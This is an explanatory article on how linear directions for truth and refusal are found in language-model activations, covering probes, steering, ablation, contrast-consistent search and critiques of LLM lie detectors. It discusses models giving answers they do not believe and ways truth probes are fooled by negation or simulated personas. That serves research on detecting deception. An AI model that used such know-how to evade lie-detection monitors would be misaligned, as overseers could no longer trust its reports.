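# How linear directions for refusal and truth were found in language models and put to use in safety

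## Activations, directions and probes

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. To make each prediction, it computes many intermediate numbers. Training determines what these numbers do, and nobody assigns them a meaning. Interpretability researchers try to work out what they represent. Between 2022 and 2024, they found that two properties that matter for AI safety, whether a statement is true and whether a chat model will refuse a request, each vary along a single direction in the space of a model's internal numbers. They could read the property by measuring how far the numbers lie along the direction, and change the model's behaviour by moving the numbers along it. Later tests narrowed both claims. Researchers have also used such directions to analyse jailbreaks (inputs or interventions that make a model comply with a request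 its developers trained it to refuse), to steer models and to look for lies.

Developers make a chat model by fine-tuning a network that already predicts text, which means training it further to follow instructions and refuse harmful ones. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied open chat models in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. Some of the models learned to do this from example replies, and others from preference optimisation, which makes a model more likely to give replies preferred in comparisons.

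### What a transformer carries from layer to layer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. It then passes these vectors through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gave the standard description of this process. Each token has one running vector, called the residual stream. Every layer takes the stream as input and adds its output to it. The stream does no processing itself, and what a layer adds stays there unless a later layer cancels it.

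Each layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from the current token and those before it, and a block called an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) then transforms each token's vector separately. For the token at position i, with details such as normalisation left out, one layer computes

y_i = x_i + Attention(x_1, …, x_i)

new x_i = y_i + MLP(y_i)

An activation is the model's vector for one token at one layer. It has hundreds of entries in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones. After the last layer, a matrix turns the vector into a probability for every possible next token.

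Because layers only add to the stream, an activation is the sum of the token's starting vector and everything that earlier layers contributed. Elhage and colleagues also noted that the individual entries of the stream have no special status. If the whole space were rotated, and the matrices that interact with it were rotated to match, the model would behave exactly the same. So there is little reason to expect any single entry to stand for something by itself. It is more natural to look for a direction, which combines all the entries with different weights.

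### From word vectors to the linear representation hypothesis

A model represents a property linearly if an activation's position along a fixed direction in activation space tracks that property. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trace the idea's prominence to 2013 work on word embeddings, the vectors that a network learns for single words. The vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen" was close to "man" minus "woman", as if one direction represented gender. Researchers soon questioned how general this was. One widely used set of embeddings scored 75% on a test of such analogies, but below 30% on a larger test with more kinds of relation.

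With language models, the idea became a hypothesis about activations in general. An early piece of evidence came from a small transformer trained on move lists from the board game Othello. Linear classifiers could read from its activations, with 99% accuracy, whether the piece on a square belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. Earlier linear classifiers for whether the piece was black or white had been right only 62 to 75% of the time, which could have been mistaken for evidence that the model didn't represent the board linearly.

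Researchers only partly understand why training produces such directions. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) uses a simplified model of next-token prediction to show that the training objective, together with the way gradient descent searches for a solution, favours linear representations of concepts. Lee and colleagues object that such proofs cover only the last layer, whereas experiments tend to find the cleanest directions in the middle of the network; nobody has explained this difference.

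Not every property is linear. Some language models represent the days of the week as a circle, which no single direction can capture. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) conclude that linear representation is a useful approximation in some settings but not a universal law. The weak form of the hypothesis, that some properties are linear, seems safe, but it is almost impossible to refute because any property that turns out not to be linear can be treated as an exception. Lee and colleagues therefore ask for claims that name the model, the layer, the property and the data. By this standard, "truth is a direction" is too vague, but an experiment could contradict the claim that one direction at layer 15 of a particular model separates true from false statements about cities.

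### Estimating a direction

The simplest way to estimate a direction is the difference-in-means. One collects activations for two classes of input, for instance true and false statements, or harmful and harmless requests, averages each class, and subtracts:

r = (mean of class A) − (mean of class B)

The result has a direction, along which the two averages differ, and a length, which says how far apart they are.

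A linear probe is a classifier that scores an activation by a weighted sum of its entries, w · x + b, and assigns it to one class if the score is above zero. The weights w also define a direction. Researchers often fit w and b by logistic regression, which adjusts them until the scores predict the labels as well as possible. The resulting direction can differ from the difference-in-means. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) give the example of a model that represents truth along one direction and an unrelated feature along another that is not perpendicular to it. The unrelated feature then affects the truth score, and logistic regression changes the weights to compensate. The resulting probe classifies better but no longer points along the truth direction. The difference-in-means still does, as long as the unrelated feature is balanced across the two classes. Marks and Tegmark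 turned it into a classifier called the mass-mean probe.

*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) makes the same distinction in general terms, between the vector that represents a feature and the vector that reads it out. If the directions for "cat" and "happy" overlap, the best vector for reading out "cat" is perpendicular to "happy", so it differs from the "cat" direction. Such overlap may well be common. Many researchers suspect that models represent far more features than they have dimensions, an idea known as superposition. If so, the directions cannot all be perpendicular.

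Papers on probes often report their success as AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the chance that a detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. For example, if a lie detector gives three lies the scores 6, 5 and 2 and three honest answers the scores 4, 1 and 0, the lie scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, and the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Because AUROC does not depend on the threshold for raising an alarm, it is convenient for comparing detectors, but a high value does not guarantee that a threshold chosen on one set of data will work on another.

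### Adding and removing a direction

Steering means adding a multiple of a direction to activations while the model runs. In the plainest case the multiple is one, and each activation x becomes

x + r

Directional ablation removes the component of x that lies along r. Let u be the unit vector of r, which is r divided by its own length. The projection of x on u, written u · x, measures how far x reaches in that direction, and ablation subtracts exactly that much:

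x − (u · x) u

For example, suppose activations have two dimensions, and the mean activation is (5, 4) for class A and (2, 0) for class B. The difference between the means is r = (3, 4), which has length 5, so the unit vector in that direction is u = (0.6, 0.8). The class means have projections of 6.2 and 1.2 on u, so a probe that scores activations by projection could put its threshold halfway between them, at 3.7.

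An activation at (1, 1) has a projection of 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4, and the probe assigns it to class B. Adding r moves the activation to (4, 5) and raises its projection by 5, the length of r, to 2.4 + 4 = 6.4. The probe now assigns it to class A.

Ablating (4, 5) means subtracting 6.4 times u, or (3.84, 5.12). That leaves (0.16, −0.12), whose projection on u is zero. Ablating the original (1, 1) gives the same point, because the two activations differed only along r. Ablation erases any difference between inputs along this direction, but it does not turn a member of class A into a typical member of class B, because class B's mean projection is 1.2, not zero.

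The example exaggerates how much ablation removes. Its vector shrinks from length 6.4 to 0.2 in a plane, where ablation leaves only one other direction. In a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions, ablation leaves 4,095 unchanged, and a vector pointing in a random direction would lose on average 1/4,096 of its squared length. Real activations are not random and can lose more, and ablation also removes part of any feature whose direction overlaps with r. For this reason, when Arditi and colleagues selected a refusal direction from many candidates, they also checked how much the model's other behaviour changed.

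### Why reading a property does not show that the model uses it

A successful probe shows that information is present in a model's activations, but not that the model uses it. In *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review of the method, Belinkov (2021) explains that researchers train the probe separately, after the model is finished, so the probe's accuracy doesn't measure what the model does with its activations. Some of that accuracy may also come from the probe rather than the model. Belinkov describes a check by Hewitt and Liang, who trained probes on randomised labels, which a probe can only memorise. Non-linear probes tended to do well on these labels too, while linear probes did much worse on them than on real labels. This is one good reason to keep probes linear, although a linear probe still doesn't show whether the model uses the information.

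Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, showed that a network can carry information that its task gives it no reason to use. They trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only pairs in which every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. Yet a probe recovered the tense of new sentences from one such model with 82.8% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. For a model trained on an equally large sample with mixed tenses, the figure was 82.9%. Much of the information came from the pretrained word embeddings that the models started with. When the researchers started from random embeddings instead, accuracy fell to between 60 and 63%. The networks were small and older in design than the transformer, and the probe was not linear, but the argument does not depend on these details.

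Testing whether a model uses a property encoded in its activations requires intervening on them. In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar and colleagues proposed removing the property and seeing whether the model's behaviour changes. A follow-up, *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025), lists the steps. Researchers first establish that the model contains the property, then remove it and measure whether the model gets worse at predicting the next word. Next, they remove the same amount of random information from a copy of the model and check that this does less damage. Finally, they restore the property from outside and check that performance recovers. The random control matters most, since almost any damage to activations will make a model somewhat worse.

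Directional ablation and steering apply the same logic to a single direction. If ablating the direction removes a behaviour, the behaviour depended on it, at least on the inputs tested. If adding the direction produces the behaviour, the direction is sufficient for it. But Barez and colleagues caution that a direction that steers refusal may not be the only internal structure that produces refusal, or the model's whole representation of it. A probe's accuracy is a poor guide to how its direction will do on these tests. Marks and Tegmark found that probes with very similar accuracy differed greatly in how far their directions could shift a model's answers.

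### Truth, belief, honesty and the answer a task asks for

Work on "truth" in language models deals with at least four different things. The truth of a statement depends on the world alone. The model's belief is what its internal computation treats as true, and it can be wrong (whether "belief" is the right word for a network is a matter of dispute, and here it means no more than this). Honesty concerns the relation between what the model says and what it believes. The prescribed answer is whatever the task or the user asks for, which may be a falsehood. The four usually agree, and so they are easy to mix up. Suppose someone asks for the capital of Australia, which is Canberra:

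| What happens | Is the answer true? | Does the model believe it? | Is the model honest? | Is it the answer asked for? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model believes "Canberra" and says so | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| The model believes "Sydney" and says so | no | yes | yes | no |
| The model believes "Canberra" and says "Sydney" to mislead | no | no | no | no |
| The user requests a wrong answer; the model believes "Canberra" and says "Sydney" | no | no | disputable, as it misleads nobody | yes |

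A lie detector should respond to the third case but not the second, whereas a probe for factual truth would treat the two alike. A probe trained only on the first and third cases could have learned to detect any of the four properties, because the properties always vary together in those data.

Marks and Tegmark limited their claims to the truth or falsehood of plain factual statements, such as one placing Denver in Vietnam. They did not study question answering, deception or compliance with a request for a wrong answer. They acknowledged that, because their statements were all simple and uncontroversial, a direction that separates the true ones from the false ones might instead track what most people believe. Distinguishing the two would require true statements that most people disbelieve, or false ones that most people accept.

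## The search for what a model knows without using labels

Someone has to decide which statements are true before a probe can be fitted on labelled statements. This is easy for statements about cities and countries, harder for questions that people tend to get wrong, and impossible when nobody can check the answer. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to find out, without any labels, what a model knows.

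Burns and colleagues worried that training could lead models to give false answers. A model trained to imitate human text may repeat common misconceptions, and one trained to write text that people rate highly may learn to produce falsehoods that the raters can't detect. Making models larger would probably not solve this, because the problem comes from the training objective. But information about what is true is useful for many tasks, so a model might represent it internally even when its output is false. Paul Christiano and colleagues had already described "eliciting latent knowledge" as a theoretical problem, asking for a method that would work in the worst case. Burns and colleagues approached it experimentally, using existing models.

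### Contrast-consistent search

Contrast-consistent search (CCS) relies on the fact that if a statement is true, its negation is false. The researchers take a set of yes-no questions and write out each one twice, once with each answer, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". One version must be true, but the method doesn't use labels to mark which one. The researchers then run the model on both versions and record its activation at the last token of each.

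The two activations differ for at least two reasons. One text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No", and one is true and the other false. To remove the first difference, the researchers subtract the mean activation of all the "Yes" versions from each of them, then do the same for the "No" versions. Both sets now have the same mean, so a linear probe can't give every "Yes" a high score and every "No" a low one.

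The next step is to fit the probe. It computes the usual weighted sum, w · x + b, and a sigmoid function turns the sum into a number between 0 and 1, which serves as the probability that the text is true. If p⁺ is the probability for the "Yes" version and p⁻ the probability for the "No" version, the loss for one question is

loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [min(p⁺, p⁻)]²

Training adjusts w and b to minimize the average loss. The first term, the consistency loss, is zero when the two probabilities sum to one. On its own, it would allow a useless probe that always gives 0.5. The second term, the confidence loss, rules this out because it is small only when one of the probabilities is close to zero.

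For a good pair such as p⁺ = 0.9 and p⁻ = 0.1, the loss is (0.9 − 0.9)² + 0.1² = 0.01. For a bad pair such as 0.8 and 0.7, which makes "Yes" and "No" both likely, it is (0.8 − 0.3)² + 0.7² = 0.74. A pair of 0.5 and 0.5, which favors neither answer, has a loss of 0.25.

To answer a question, the method averages p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ and predicts "Yes" if the result is above 0.5. However, the pair 0.1 and 0.9 has the same loss as 0.9 and 0.1, so a fitted probe may have true and false reversed. Burns and colleagues scored both readings against the correct answers and kept the better one, so accuracy could never fall below 50%. They also sketched a way to choose between the readings without labels.

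### How well it worked

Burns and colleagues tried the method on ten datasets and six models, the largest of which had about 11 billion parameters. The tasks included judging whether a film review was positive, sorting texts by topic, choosing the right ending for a story and answering questions about a passage. They compared the method with zero-shot prompting, which means asking the model without giving it examples and taking the answer it gives the higher probability. They corrected this baseline for any general preference for one of the answers.

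CCS was right 71.2% of the time on average, against 67.2% for the corrected baseline and 83.7% for logistic regression with labels. These averages exclude T0 because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets. Compared with the baseline, CCS raised accuracy from 58.8% to 71.5% for T5 but lowered it from 64.3% to 62.1% for RoBERTa. CCS also depended less on the wording of the prompt. A probe fitted on one task often worked on others, even when the answers changed from "Yes" and "No" to "Positive" and "Negative", which suggests that it hadn't just learned a quirk of one dataset.

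In the most interesting test, the researchers tried to push models toward wrong answers by putting a series of wrongly answered questions before each prompt, expecting the models to continue the pattern. Most models were unaffected, but UnifiedQA's baseline accuracy dropped from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on the same model went from 82.1% to 83.8%. The model seems to have known better than it answered, although the prefix may have hurt it simply because the input was unusual. Burns and colleagues mention in a footnote that a prefix of correctly answered questions had a similar effect. The result also depended on which activations CCS used. Its accuracy held up on activations from the encoder, which processes the question, but fell from 81.0% to 73.5% on those from the decoder, which produces the answer.

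In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns et al. did not test their method on models that lie or deceive because they knew of no suitable set-up. They also noted that the method can work only if the model can judge whether an input is true and does so while processing it.

### A probe trained with labels

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, took the more conventional approach of training on labels. They collected 6,084 true and false statements on six topics, such as cities, animals and chemical elements, and trained a classifier, SAPLMA, on the activations that each statement produced. SAPLMA was a small neural network with three hidden layers, so it was not limited to a single direction. To check that it had learned more than facts about particular topics, they trained it on five topics and tested it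 on the sixth.

At the best layer, average accuracy was 71% for OPT-6.7b and 83% for LLaMA-2-7b. Accuracy varied by topic, from 92% on cities to 69% on chemical elements for LLaMA-2, perhaps because the model had seen more text about cities. OPT did little better than guessing when given a few labelled examples and asked to judge the next statement.

Accuracy was lower on 245 statements that OPT had generated itself, at 56 to 64% depending on the layer, and the classifier called about 70% of them true. Using some of these statements to choose a stricter threshold raised accuracy on the rest to as much as 71%. The paper's title uses "lying" loosely. Most of the statements came from tables of facts, and when OPT did write a false sentence, there was no evidence that it had represented the sentence as false while writing it.

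Azaria and Mitchell compared their gain of nearly 20 percentage points over zero-shot prompting with the 4-point gain of CCS. The comparison isn't very informative, because the models, tasks and baselines all differed. In Burns and colleagues' experiments, logistic regression with labels beat the baseline by 16.5 points, so labels probably account for much of the difference between the two gains.

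### Negated statements and the question of belief

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), philosophers B.A. Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann tested both methods on a larger model, LLaMA 30b. They first rebuilt the supervised probe and got results similar to the original, with about 82% accuracy on scientific facts that the probe had not seen in training. Then they negated the facts, turning "The earth orbits the sun" into "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Accuracy fell to between 37 and 41%, which is worse than guessing, as one would expect if the "not" had little effect on the probe's output. Even after they added the original facts and several hundred negated statements about companies to the training data, the probe got only 53 to 60% of the negated facts right.

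CCS did no better. Its probes reached a low loss on pairs made of a statement and its negation, but were right only 50 to 57% of the time. Many had learned to detect negation rather than truth. At the last layer, one probe gave affirmative statements an average probability of 0.968 and negated ones 0.035, although about half of each were true. Subtracting each set's mean should have prevented this in a linear probe, but the probes for which Levinstein and Herrmann report figures had a hidden layer, and a non-linear probe can separate two sets with the same mean. They acknowledge that a better normalisation might help.

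Their main objection would still apply with a better normalisation. A supervised probe learns to predict labels, and people can only label statements whose truth is fairly obvious. The probe may therefore have found common belief, the alternative that Marks and Tegmark acknowledged for their own data, or a property such as "true and easy to verify online". CCS needs no labels, but it has a similar problem because it relies on logical coherence, which common beliefs also largely have. If most people believe a statement, they generally don't believe its negation.

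Levinstein and Herrmann also ask when a probe's output counts as the model's belief. Suppose an uncle's predictions about share prices are always wrong. His nephew could make excellent forecasts by reversing them, but the reversed predictions would not be the uncle's beliefs, because the uncle doesn't act on them. Levinstein and Herrmann adopt three conditions from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding. An activation pattern represents a property only if the pattern carries information about the property, the model uses the pattern for its task, and the pattern can misrepresent the property. A probe's accuracy is evidence only for the first condition.

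The outputs of CCS also don't measure how confident a model is. Probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 have a loss of 0.16, while 0.99 and 0.01 have a loss of 0.0001. Training therefore pushes the probe's outputs toward 0 and 1, however certain the model is.

Despite this, Levinstein and Herrmann think language models could have beliefs. They reject some critics' argument that a system which only predicts the next token can't be sensitive to truth. Keeping track of what is true could help a model predict text, they argue, just as an investor who cares only about profit may still need beliefs about companies to make money. They consider it largely an empirical question whether models keep track of truth.

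### Other features with the same loss

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind and Google Research made the objection about coherence precise in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023). They proved that for any way of sorting questions into two groups, some probe reproduces the sorting and has the lowest possible loss.

For example, suppose Alice answers four questions and gets two wrong. For each question, one probe gives a probability of 1 to the version with the correct answer and 0 to the other version. A second probe instead gives 1 to the version with Alice's answer, whether or not she is right.

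| Question | Correct answer | Alice's answer | Truth probe (p⁺, p⁻) | Alice probe (p⁺, p⁻) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? | yes | yes | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Is 7 an even number? | no | yes | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Is Paris in Spain? | no | no | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| Is ice frozen water? | yes | no | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |

In every row, both pairs sum to one and contain a zero, so both probes have a loss of zero. Yet the Alice probe is right only half the time. Its loss would still be zero if coin tosses replaced Alice's answers. A probe can reach zero loss by tracking any feature that takes opposite values in the "Yes" and "No" versions of the same question.

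The proof shows that such probes exist, but it doesn't show that training finds them or that a linear probe can express them. Farquhar and colleagues tested this with prompts made from film reviews. They added "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest, then fitted probes on activations from Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. Accuracy at telling whether a review was positive fell to 50%. Many of the CCS probes instead predicted perfectly which word the prompt contained, while others, which differed only in their random starting weights, did not.

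In a more realistic version, the prompt described Alice as an expert whose answers everybody copies and gave her opinion of each review, again chosen at random. The probes learned her opinion instead of the review's sentiment. With a model fine-tuned to follow instructions, the result was similarly clear only when the prompt repeated her opinion several times. In another experiment, the prompt didn't state Alice's opinion of the text being classified, but earlier examples showed her answering correctly except about companies, because she disliked capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes then reproduced her wrong answers about companies while remaining fairly accurate on everything else.

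These experiments show that the probes can miss the truth, but they don't quite show that the probes find a character's beliefs. Farquhar and colleagues note that in the film-review test, the probe might only have detected whether the word "positive" or "negative" in Alice's opinion matched the word at the end of the prompt.

Farquhar and colleagues also questioned how much the consistency loss contributes. Burns and colleagues had tried a simpler method, which subtracts one activation in each pair from the other and takes the direction along which the differences vary most, called the top principal component. This method doesn't use the rule that the two probabilities in a pair sum to one, but its average accuracy was 70.1%, against 71.2% for CCS. Farquhar and colleagues found that the two methods also tended to agree on individual questions. They argue that both methods find whichever feature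 is most prominent in the activations of the contrast pairs, which is sometimes truth.

Researchers still disagree about how many features in a model behave like truth. Burns argued that there are only a few, so researchers could list them and pick out the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues think there are many, because predicting text from the internet requires keeping track of what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe. Nobody has counted them, but the Alice experiments make Burns's view less plausible.

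### What later work fixed

Several researchers have since improved the method. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) introduced a technique that normalises groups of similar activations separately, which helps remove distractions such as a random word. The technique does not separate what the model treats as true in general from what it treats as true while simulating a character.

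Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, explained why CCS favours prominent features. Without the confidence loss, the accuracy of linear probes on LLaMA-2-7b dropped from 99% to 70% on statements about cities. It stayed low even when they ruled out the two ways a probe could give 0.5 to everything. The confidence loss must therefore do more than prevent that solution, and they found that it pulls the probe toward directions along which activations vary a lot. This helps the probe avoid directions with hardly any variation, where every probability is close to 0.5 and each pair sums to about one whatever the direction represents. But it also biases the probe toward prominent features.

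They propose to measure consistency relative to variation. Adding the two activations of a pair cancels any feature that takes opposite values in them, so a good direction is one along which these sums vary little compared with the activations themselves. Standard linear algebra finds this direction directly and is about as accurate as CCS. It needs no random starting point, so the results are reproducible. However, any feature that flips between the two versions still meets the criterion.

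In Schouten and Bloem's tests, CCS was almost perfect on three datasets of simple statements, including the one about cities, and close to chance on two others that test reasoning about short texts. They also reproduced a finding from *Truth is Universal* (2024) that models encode truth together with polarity, meaning whether a statement is affirmative or negated. This could explain why a probe trained only on affirmative statements fails on negated ones.

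Farquhar and colleagues had predicted that simulated characters would cause problems for later methods too. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) asked three models to adopt personas with false beliefs, such as a conspiracy theorist, and applied eight probes from earlier work to their answers. Many of the probes failed, especially at distinguishing correct from incorrect answers given under the same persona.

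Researchers were still developing CCS in late 2025. Besides Schouten and Bloem's version, *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (2025) uses CCS to build new measures of how robust a model's knowledge is. Other studies have used Azaria and Mitchell's supervised probe. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) uses it as a non-linear truth classifier, and *LUMOS* (2026) adapts it to multiple-choice questions by scoring each option and picking the one with the highest score.

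## True and false statements in LLaMA-2

A truth probe that fails when "not" is inserted into a statement was probably measuring something other than truth. Marks and Tegmark responded to this problem with experiments on LLaMA-2, a family of open models from Meta with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They asked whether such a model has a single representation of truth that covers statements of different topics and forms, or only features that correlate with truth in some datasets but not others.

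### Separating truth from likelihood

Marks and Tegmark built small datasets, each with one topic and one sentence template, so that the statements in a dataset differ in little besides their truth. One dataset has statements about which country a city is in, another has translations of Spanish words, and two more have comparisons of numbers between fifty-one and ninety-nine, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four". Other datasets negate the city and translation statements with "not", or join two city statements with "and" or "or".

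Marks and Tegmark built the datasets to remove clues that a probe might have used. They drew the wrong countries for false statements in proportion to how often each country appeared in the true ones. China has many large cities, so if they had chosen each country with equal probability, most statements ending in "China" would have been true. In the "and" dataset, each half of a statement is independently true with probability 1/√2 (about 0.71), so half of the combined statements are true.

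The most serious rival to truth is likelihood. A language model's training teaches it to predict text, so its activations must carry information about how likely a text is, and true sentences are often likelier than false ones. The correlation coefficient r measures how closely two quantities move together, from 1 for perfect agreement to −1 for perfect opposition. Between the truth of a statement and the log probability that LLaMA-2-70B gave it, the correlations were:

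| Dataset | Example | r |
|---|---|---|
| Cities | "The city of Baghdad is in China." (false) | .85 |
| Negated cities | "The city of Baghdad is not in China." (true) | −.63 |
| Translations | "The Spanish word 'silla' means 'neighbor'." (false) | .95 |
| Negated translations | "The Spanish word 'silla' does not mean 'neighbor'." (true) | −.89 |

The correlation between a statement's likelihood and its truth changes sign under negation because the model still associates a city with its country after "not". Given "The city of Paris is not in", LLaMA-2-70B rates "France" as the most probable country, although it makes the sentence false. A probe that measured likelihood instead of truth would do well on statements about cities and badly on their negated versions.

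As a control, Marks and Tegmark also made a dataset that varies in likelihood but not in truth. It contains 10,000 passages of non-factual text generated by an earlier model, LLaMA-13B. Each passage ends in either the model's most likely next token or its hundredth most likely.

### Where the model keeps the information

A model has an activation for every token at every layer, and most of them are unrelated to whether a sentence is true. To find the relevant ones, Marks and Tegmark used patching, which copies an activation from one run of a model into another. They gave the model two statements labelled TRUE or FALSE, then had it label the false statement that Chicago is in Canada. They also replaced Chicago with Toronto, which makes the statement true, and stored the activations from that run. Then they reran the Chicago version many times, each time replacing the activation at one token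 and one layer with its counterpart from the Toronto run, and measured how far the model's answer moved from FALSE towards TRUE.

Replacing activations over the city's name had a large effect, as expected, since this more or less turns Chicago into Toronto. So did replacing late activations at the end of the prompt, where the model's next word is already determined. The most interesting effect came from replacing activations over the last word of the statement and the full stop after it. The full stop is the same in both versions, so any difference in its activations must come from earlier tokens through attention. Information about the whole sentence seems to collect here, and Marks and Tegmark supposed that it includes whether the sentence is true. The pattern was clear in the two smaller models, but in the 70B model it appeared for cities but not for translations.

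Reading activations at the full stop also keeps the last word from affecting the result. When Marks and Tegmark read them at the last word instead, their plots sometimes grouped statements by that word, with all those ending in "China" together whether true or false. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026), an independent researcher's study of small models, measured this effect at the input to the first layer, where no truth signal should exist because the model has not yet computed anything. Reading at the last word gave an average AUROC of 0.534 across six models, whereas reading at a full stop gives exactly 0.5, which is chance.

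### Plots and transfer between datasets

Marks and Tegmark next gave the models plain statements, without examples or a question about truth. They plotted the activations along their top two principal components, which can be found without labels. For the 13B and 70B models, the true and false statements formed visibly separate clusters. The design of the datasets helps produce this separation, because the statements in each dataset differ in little besides truth.

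True and false statements did not always separate in the same direction across datasets. In the 7B model, number comparisons grouped by surface features such as the word "eighty". In the 13B model, true and false comparisons separated, but in opposite directions for "larger than" and "smaller than". The two shared a direction only in the 70B model. Directions also varied across the layers of the 13B model. Those for statements about cities and for their negations were opposite in early layers, then at right angles, and finally the same.

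Marks and Tegmark suggest that the model first computes something like whether two things are closely associated, as Beijing and China are. This feature correlates positively with truth for statements like "Beijing is in China" and negatively for statements like "Beijing is not in China". A more abstract feature, which correlates positively with truth for both kinds of statement, becomes prominent only later. If so, training a probe on statements together with their negations should help, because association no longer predicts the label.

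Marks and Tegmark trained probes on one dataset, or on a pair of datasets with opposite statements, and tested them on the others. Adding negated statements about cities to the original ones raised average accuracy, mostly through better results on negated translations. Transfer also improved with model size. In the 13B and 70B models, probes trained only on "larger than" and "smaller than" number comparisons correctly classified more than 95% of the statements about translations. This held for logistic regression, contrast-consistent search and difference-in-means. The comparisons and translations share neither topic nor template, so it is hard to explain the transfer unless the probes had picked up something close to truth.

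Probes trained on likely and unlikely text did well on translations, where likely statements are nearly always true, but worse than chance on datasets where likelihood and truth diverge. So the models linearly represent something relevant to truth beyond the likelihood of the text.

### Mass-mean probing

A small example shows how logistic regression can tilt away from the truth direction. Suppose that activations have two dimensions, that truth adds (1, 0) to a true statement and (−1, 0) to a false one, and that an unrelated feature, say formality, adds (2, 2) to a formal statement and (−2, −2) to an informal one:

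| Statement | Activation | Score along (1, 0) | Score along (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, formal | (3, 2) | 3 | 1 |
| True, informal | (−1, −2) | −1 | 1 |
| False, formal | (1, 2) | 1 | −1 |
| False, informal | (−3, −2) | −3 | −1 |

The mean activation is (1, 0) for true statements and (−1, 0) for false ones, so the difference-in-means is (2, 0), which is the direction of truth. Used as a classifier with a threshold of zero, it misclassifies two of the four statements because formality also shifts activations along this direction. Logistic regression gives (1, −1), which is perpendicular to the formality direction, and classifies all four correctly.

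However, (1, −1) is the worse choice for changing a statement's truth. Adding (2, 0) to the false formal statement gives (3, 2), exactly the activation of the true formal one. Adding (1, −1) instead gives (2, 1). This raises the logistic score by the same amount and makes the statement true, but it also halves its formality.

Mass-mean probing keeps the two jobs apart. Its direction θ is the difference-in-means. To classify unfamiliar kinds of data, the probe scores an activation x by θ · x. To classify more data of the kind it was fitted on, it uses

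θ · Σ⁻¹x

where Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how the entries vary together within each class. With some independent noise of variance 1 added to each entry in the example, Σ has rows (5, 4) and (4, 5), and the corrected score points along (5, −4), close to the logistic answer. Marks and Tegmark prove that the two agree exactly if both classes are normally distributed with the same covariance and the data are unlimited. A mass-mean probe can therefore classify about as well as logistic regression and still supply a separate direction for interventions.

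### Changing the model's verdict

For the intervention, Marks and Tegmark gave the model two translations labelled TRUE or FALSE, then a third to label. They added a probe's direction to the activations over the end of the third statement if it was false, and subtracted the direction if it was true. They scaled each direction so that adding it to the average activations for false statements would give the same probe output as the average activations for true ones. None of the probes had been trained on translations.

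The measure is the normalised indirect effect (NIE). Let PD be the probability of "TRUE" minus the probability of "FALSE", averaged over statements, with PD⁺ for true statements, PD⁻ for false ones and PD⁻* for false ones after the intervention. Then

NIE (false to true) = (PD⁻* − PD⁻) / (PD⁺ − PD⁻)

Suppose PD⁺ is 0.6 and PD⁻ is −0.4, and the intervention raises the value for false statements to 0.4. The NIE is (0.4 + 0.4) / (0.6 + 0.4) = 0.8, so the intervention has covered 80% of the distance between false and true statements. An NIE of 0 means the intervention had no effect, and an NIE of 1 means the model labels false statements TRUE as confidently as it labels true ones. The formula for the other direction swaps the roles of true and false statements.

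For the 13B model, the values were:

| Training data | Method | False to true | True to false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Logistic regression | .13 | .19 |
| Cities | Mass-mean | .77 | .90 |
| Cities and negated cities | Logistic regression | .33 | .52 |
| Cities and negated cities | Contrast-consistent search | .31 | .73 |
| Cities and negated cities | Mass-mean | .85 | .97 |
| "Larger" and "smaller" | Logistic regression | .07 | .13 |
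| "Larger" and "smaller" | Mass-mean | .26 | .53 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Logistic regression | .05 | .08 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Mass-mean | .70 | .54 |

With the invented baselines above, an NIE of .33 would leave PD at −0.07, still slightly favoring FALSE, while an NIE of .85 would raise it to 0.45. The truth probes' accuracy on translations did not reveal this difference. Mass-mean directions had a much smaller advantage in the 70B model, where they scored .81 and .95 with cities and negated cities, compared with .61 and 1.00 for logistic regression.

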